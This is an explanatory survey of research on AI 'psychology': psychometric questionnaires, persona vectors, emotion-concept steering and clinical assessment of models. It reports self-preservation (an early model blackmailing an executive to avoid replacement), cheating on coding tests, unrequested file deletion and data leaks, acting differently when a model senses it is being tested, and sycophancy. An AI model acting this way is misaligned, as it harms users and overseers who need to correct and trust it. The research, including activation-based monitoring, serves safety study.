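In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested models' decisions directly. They gave 12 chat models a questionnaire on the Big Five (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and another on self-regulation. The models then did tasks that measured risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty about their own confidence, and sycophancy. The sycophancy task tested whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma when it saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion.

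About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable raised its agreeableness score but had no detectable effect on its sycophancy. The largest models did somewhat better. Qwen-235B matched the human direction 82% of the time, the only result clearly above chance. Models newer than those of 2025 might therefore show a closer link between traits and behavior.

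The questionnaires had looked good by another standard, because chat models gave steadier answers than base models and their traits were related to one another much as they are in people. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) treats this kind of resemblance to human data and the ability to predict outcomes as separate hypotheses about a model's answers. Han and colleagues' results justify the separation, because a network trained on human writing could reproduce the relationships among human answers without behaving as its own answers suggest.

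Defenders of self-report can reply that the Big Five was a poor choice of test. Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above about 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Largely the same team took up this objection in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards a specific task, such as whether they intended to flip cards carefully in a card game, and then had them do the task in the same conversation. Across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, the models' answers correlated with their behaviour at 0.40 on average, similar to the figure for people, while the best Big Five traits reached only 0.06 to 0.07.

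However, the models could see their own answers while doing the task. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the link disappeared for sycophancy. It survived for honesty and stereotyping, where behaviour changed little from one conversation to the next. For stereotyping, the link was negative even within a conversation, meaning that the more firmly a model stated its intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its responses were. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as support for their theory, because people who try to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. A simpler interpretation is that the models' stated intentions were wrong. For a questionnaire to predict what a deployed model will do, the link needs to hold across conversations, since users rarely begin by asking a chatbot about its intentions.

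Another defence is that the fault lies with the human concepts. Löhn and colleagues had suggested developing separate constructs for language models, and Feuillade--Montixi and Kees had called for "species-specific" tests. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) built a 300-item questionnaire about chatbot behaviour, such as refusing too readily or adding unrequested disclaimers. Contreras gave it to 25 models 30 times each, found five stable factors in the answers, and had 151 people rate 2,500 samples of the models' open-ended writing.

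The new questionnaire was highly reliable, but its scores barely correlated with the human ratings (0.09 on average). Verbosity was a partial exception, at 0.40. These results are strong evidence that borrowed human concepts were not the whole problem. Contreras also had language models rate the samples. On responsiveness, the models' self-reports agreed much better with these ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18), so a researcher who used only model judges would have overestimated the questionnaire's validity.

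The multiple-choice format may be part of the problem. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings, compared standard closed-answer scales with versions that models answered in their own words. Across 14 models, the closed scales did not predict authoritarian responses in realistic settings (a median correlation of 0.01), while the open versions did (0.65). With so few models, the second figure is very uncertain (95% interval 0.02 to 0.91). Open answers also weaken the case for self-report itself, because a model that writes freely about authority is already showing some of the behaviour the test is meant to predict.

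### How AI papers use psychology

Computer scientists do much of this testing, and they do not always know the psychology they borrow. In *The Incomplete Bridge*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that about a quarter (1,006) of 3,962 papers on language models from leading AI venues, mostly from 2023 and 2024, cited at least one psychology paper. The two most cited psychology papers describe statistics for measuring agreement between human raters. Many citations therefore reflect the use of a standard tool and are weak evidence of whether AI researchers regard models as psychological subjects.

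Dual-process theory, which divides thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation, was the most cited theory, followed by theory of mind. Jiang and colleagues used theory of mind as a case study of misuse. Some papers treat two children's tests as equivalent, although in one the child has to work out what a character believes and in the other, which is harder, what a character believes about someone else's belief. Others cite only the most famous studies or leave out the original researchers' doubts. AI researchers also tend to take their psychology from other AI papers, so a misreading can spread to papers by people who haven't read the original study. The case study shows that these errors occur but doesn't measure how common they are.

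Academics and LessWrong writers seem to have had little direct contact. The August 2024 *Machine Psychology* lists no LessWrong posts in its references, although the LessWrong series had appeared by then. The nearest thing to a link is a 2023 *Nature* article by Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, *Role play with large language models*, which describes chatbots in terms close to janus's simulator and simulacra. Academic influence on LessWrong writers is harder to trace, because LessWrong posts usually link to sources in passing and have no reference list.

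## Anthropic: from "AI psychiatry" to "model psych"

Academic psychologists mostly judge a model by its answers, while Anthropic's researchers can also record and change the activations that come before an answer. They too gave their work a psychological name. The team, which Field called "fledgling" in August 2025, changed its name from "AI psychiatry" to "model psych" within about eight months. Neither Lindsey nor Anthropic seems to have published a reason. The newer name fits the work better, since introspection and awareness of one's situation are abilities rather than illnesses, but that doesn't show why the team changed it.

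Lindsey came to the subject from computational neuroscience, where he modelled recordings of animals' brains to work out how networks of neurons learn a task. His job now includes helping to audit models before Anthropic releases them. In one audit, the researchers found activity in the model that corresponded roughly to "this looks like a test". When they suppressed it, the model behaved worse. Someone who saw only the original transcripts might have credited the model's good behaviour to its character.

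### Persona vectors

Field's report on the new team also covered *Persona vectors*. Participants in the Anthropic Fellows programme, a six-month scheme that funds AI safety research, led the work, so it shows where the team started more than what the team itself produced. *Persona vectors* focused on three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate) in two small open models (Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct).

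A researcher supplies the name of a trait and a short description. A program then writes pairs of opposed instructions, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI" (the example that VentureBeat gives), along with questions to ask under each. The model answers the questions both ways while the researchers record its activations. The persona vector *v* is the difference between two averages:

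*v* = (mean activation when the response shows the trait) − (mean activation when it does not)

Each activation is a long list of numbers, so *v* is also a list, which can be pictured as a direction. Suppose a layer computed only two numbers, which averaged (5, 2) in evil answers and (1, 2) in the others. Then *v* would be (4, 0), because only the first number differs on average between the two groups. Real layers compute thousands of numbers, and the difference is usually spread over many of them.

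To measure the trait in a new response, researchers project its activation *a* onto the vector. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which applies the method to games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, writes the score as an inner product:

*s* = ⟨*a*, *v*⟩

This means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. In the two-number layer, a response at (4, 7) would score 16 and one at (1, 7) would score 4. To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of the vector to the activation as the model writes, replacing *a* with *a* + β*v*. A positive β pushes the model towards the trait, and a negative β pushes it away. Steering with the evil vector made the models talk about unethical acts, and steering with the sycophancy vector made them flatter the user.

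Anthropic describes three uses for the vectors, the first of which is monitoring. The researchers gave the models instructions that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and found that, before the model wrote anything, the projection predicted how strongly the trait would appear in its response. These instructions pushed quite openly for or against the trait. Gradual change over a long conversation, which Lindsey also described to Field as a problem, is probably harder to detect.

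The vectors can also correct or prevent a trait. When the researchers trained models on flawed data, including wrong answers to maths problems, the models became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate. Subtracting the vectors afterwards reversed these changes but made the models less capable. Adding the vectors *during* training and removing them when it ended worked better. Training changes a network only as much as it must to fit the examples, so if a vector already pushes the model towards evil, training pushes it less in that direction. This method caused little or no loss on MMLU, a standard test of knowledge and reasoning.

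Anthropic loosely compares the procedure to a vaccine, which makes the body build a defence. Here, the researchers instead remove the pressure on the network to change. Because the network doesn't learn to resist bad examples, it would presumably be as vulnerable as before to the next set.

The third use is to screen data before training. For each example, the researchers estimated how far its response would move the model along the vector, compared with the response the model would have written itself. They ranked samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, and trained models on the highest-ranked samples, the lowest-ranked samples and a random selection. The highest-ranked samples increased the trait most, even after another language model had filtered out those that displayed it openly. Some looked harmless, such as requests for romantic roleplay, which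 activated the sycophancy vector, and answers to vague questions, which encouraged hallucination.

The "psychiatric" part is that a trait goes wrong and researchers detect it, then treat or prevent it. But "wrong" here means unwanted by the developer. The same procedure finds vectors for politeness, humour and optimism, and nothing in the mathematics distinguishes a disorder from a desirable trait. Psychiatrists usually also ask whether a condition distresses patients or interferes with their lives. A sycophantic chatbot mainly harms the person it flatters, so the work resembles quality control at least as much as medicine.

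Later studies suggest that one dial per trait is too simple a picture. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites two studies of the Big Five traits. In one, the directions worked well for detecting personality but less well for changing it. In the other, the directions were not independent, so changing one trait could also change another. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports an audit of two open models in which some traits appeared by default, others responded to steering, and the standard method failed to extract at least one direction. That method compares two contrasting sets of answers, so it fails when a model refuses to produce one of them. The auditors recovered the missing direction from a related model with different training. They concluded that a map is a better metaphor for these traits than a set of sliders.

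### The case for human terms

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues argued that researchers should reason about the assistant in human terms. They treat the assistant as a character, and readers often discuss characters' beliefs and goals, though they agree that it may be a mistake to attribute these to the network itself. To generate the character's lines, the network must represent the character's traits, so anyone who understands those traits can predict how the assistant will behave in new situations. For example, if Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests, it will probably also prefer not to be trained to answer them.

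Their other reason concerns how training changes the character. For any training example, they propose asking what sort of person would give that answer. In one experiment they cite, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states. Nothing about birds implies this, but a person who used those names would probably have lived in the nineteenth century. For the same reason, they advise developers who want a chatbot to keep its instructions confidential to train it to decline to answer rather than to claim, as a liar would, that it doesn't know them.

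Some of their evidence comes from inside the network. Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" pattern in GPT-4o that could strengthen or suppress the broad misbehaviour that follows training on insecure code. The pattern was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pre-training text. Lu and colleagues found an "Assistant Axis", a direction associated with being an AI assistant. It already existed in base models, where it corresponded to helpful human characters. janus did not have this kind of support for the theory. Marks and colleagues caution that patterns left over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than patterns that post-training creates, in which case researchers will mostly find patterns that suit the theory.

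The theory is weakest where models fail in ways that no person would. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray a coherent assistant and doing it badly, just as a novelist who doesn't know when water boils will write a chemist who doesn't know either. This is plausible for any single mistake, but the same explanation could fit almost any odd behaviour unless researchers can show from the network's internals what it was trying to portray.

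They also leave open whether anything in the system besides the assistant has goals. At one extreme, the network is like an operating system that runs the assistant and has no goals of its own, so an accurate psychology of the assistant would be a nearly complete account of the system. At the other, the network is an alien agent that plays the assistant for its own purposes, and the same psychology could miss the most important part.

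### Desperation as a measured cause

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, from April 2026, is the clearest case of attaching a mental term to a measurement. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, from "happy" to "brooding", then ran the stories back through the model and identified the pattern of activity that went with each emotion. To check that the patterns tracked more than emotional words, they gave the model a message from a user who had taken some Tylenol and wanted advice, and changed only the dose. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker.

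They then tested whether the patterns affect what the model does. In one scenario, the model handles email for a fictional company and learns that an executive is about to replace it with another AI system and is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across scenarios of this kind, though the released version rarely does so in these tests. Steering the early version towards "desperate" raised the rate, and steering it towards "calm" lowered it. A moderate amount of anger also increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, giving up its leverage.

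The researchers found the same relationship in programming tasks that had no honest solution. More desperation led to more cheating, sometimes while the text stayed composed and methodical. This is the best argument for examining a model's internals, because an investigator reading the output would see the shortcut but not the desperation, and a questionnaire would depend on the model to report a state that its writing does not show.

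The study is causal evidence that a pattern associated with desperation influences behaviour, but weaker evidence that Claude *is* desperate. The pattern was also active while the model read other people's desperate emails, and Anthropic found that such patterns mostly track the emotion most relevant to the text at that moment, including the emotions of fictional characters. Other laboratories cannot repeat the experiment on Claude because they cannot access its activations, though they can try the method on open models.

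Lindsey described a less intuitive result from work on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave only to selected partners. Early versions sometimes deleted files or published private information without being asked, and *positive* emotions rose beforehand. Steering against those emotions made the model more likely to stop and reconsider. His team also watches for patterns linked to guilt during training, since they tend to appear after the model does something it represents as bad. He doesn't think developers should try to increase the guilt, because people who are constantly shamed develop other problems and a character modelled on people might do the same. This argument is the closest the team's published reasoning comes to clinical advice, and it depends heavily on the persona selection model being right.

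By the end of 2026, the wider interpretability team was prioritizing safety work with nearer-term uses. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a shift from trying to explain networks completely to monitoring models, investigating why they misbehave and studying their cognition. One reason was that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning; Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The update also uses the phrase "forensic investigation", which adds a metaphor from detective work to the medical one.

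### A psychiatrist and a catalogue of disorders

The psychiatrist's 20-hour assessment of Claude Mythos Preview takes up about three of the 244 pages in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, a report on its abilities and risks. It appears in a chapter on model welfare, which is about whether the model has experiences or interests that matter morally. Anthropic says it is deeply uncertain about this. The chapter also covers the model's statements about itself, its behaviour, its internal emotion patterns and a separate assessment by Eleos AI Research, an outside organisation.

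Anthropic concluded from all of this evidence that the model appeared to be the "most psychologically settled" it had trained, with some remaining concerns. The chapter has sections on the model's distress when it fails at a task and its excessive uncertainty about its own experiences. "Most settled" compares the model only with Anthropic's earlier ones, and is Anthropic's overall judgement rather than the psychiatrist's diagnosis.

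A clinical interview can also miss problems because Anthropic trains the Claude character to handle difficult situations gracefully, as Lindsey puts it, "the way a wise and compassionate human would". That training should make the model seem composed whether or not anything is wrong. The study of desperation found that a model can write calmly while an internal pattern makes it more likely to cheat. To address this gap, researchers working on the system card also measured emotion patterns while the model answered questions about its circumstances, a test that combines the clinical and interpretability senses of "psychiatry".

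Other writers have borrowed from psychiatry's diagnostic manuals. In *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025), Nell Watson and Ali Hessami list 32 ways in which AI systems malfunction and name them after the style of psychiatric disorders. They intend this as an analogy and do not claim that machines suffer from mental illness. Shared names could help people report and compare incidents. But a list like this groups problems by how they look, and similar behaviour can have different causes that may need different remedies. For example, one model may invent a biography because its training examples always answered such questions confidently, and another because someone trained it on careless data.

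### Whether measurements justify mental terms

Field's article on persona vectors contains the blunt objection that AI "doesn't actually have a personality or character traits" because it is a pattern matcher and a tool. On this view, words like "evil" only make the research easier to follow. Anthropic was also cautious, putting "personalities" and "moods" in quotation marks. If having a personality requires having experiences, the objection is reasonable, and finding persona vectors does not answer it. But a pattern matcher can still have stable tendencies that researchers can measure and change. The objection is also about the machine, whereas Marks and colleagues apply psychological terms to the character.

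In a 2025 position paper, Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng accept that human terms are often useful but argue that the assumptions behind them can limit research. Researchers may assume, for example, that a model must reason in natural language or that tests made for people are the right tests for it. This concern applies to the first step of Anthropic's method, because researchers who begin with a list of 171 human emotions will find patterns for human emotions and may overlook states that have no human name. Marks and colleagues describe a version of this problem in their caution about easily interpreted patterns.

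Anthropic replies that avoiding these words also has drawbacks. When its researchers call a model "desperate", they mean a specific, measurable pattern with known effects, and someone who refuses to use the word may fail to notice the pattern. They add that none of this shows whether the model feels anything. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach to "consciousness", an even more contentious word. It borrows the idea of "access consciousness", which means that information is available for reasoning and report, and takes no position on subjective experience. Such definitions are clear in a paper, but headlines may omit them, and readers who know "desperate" only as a feeling may overlook them.

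The words are worth that risk if they help researchers predict what a model will do. The name "desperate" suggests that the pattern should grow with each failed attempt at a task and subside once the tests pass, and Anthropic observed both. The name "direction 112" would not have suggested either, though the finding that the pattern increases blackmail would be the same. The name "positive emotion" was less helpful with Mythos Preview, since few people would have guessed that positive emotion comes before deleting someone's files. For a fair test, researchers could write down what each human term implies before they run an experiment, then compare their predictions with those of colleagues who used a neutral description.

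Jan Betley, first author on the study that discovered the effects of training on insecure code, offers one candidate for a neutral description. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) argues that the current language for describing models is probably holding back alignment research. Betley prefers "cognitive patterns", meaning computations inside a model that influence its actions and that particular contexts can activate. Training strengthens some of these patterns and weakens others, so the term stays close to how training shapes a model's behavior. It requires fewer assumptions than "desperation" or "persona", but it also gives researchers fewer hints about where to look.
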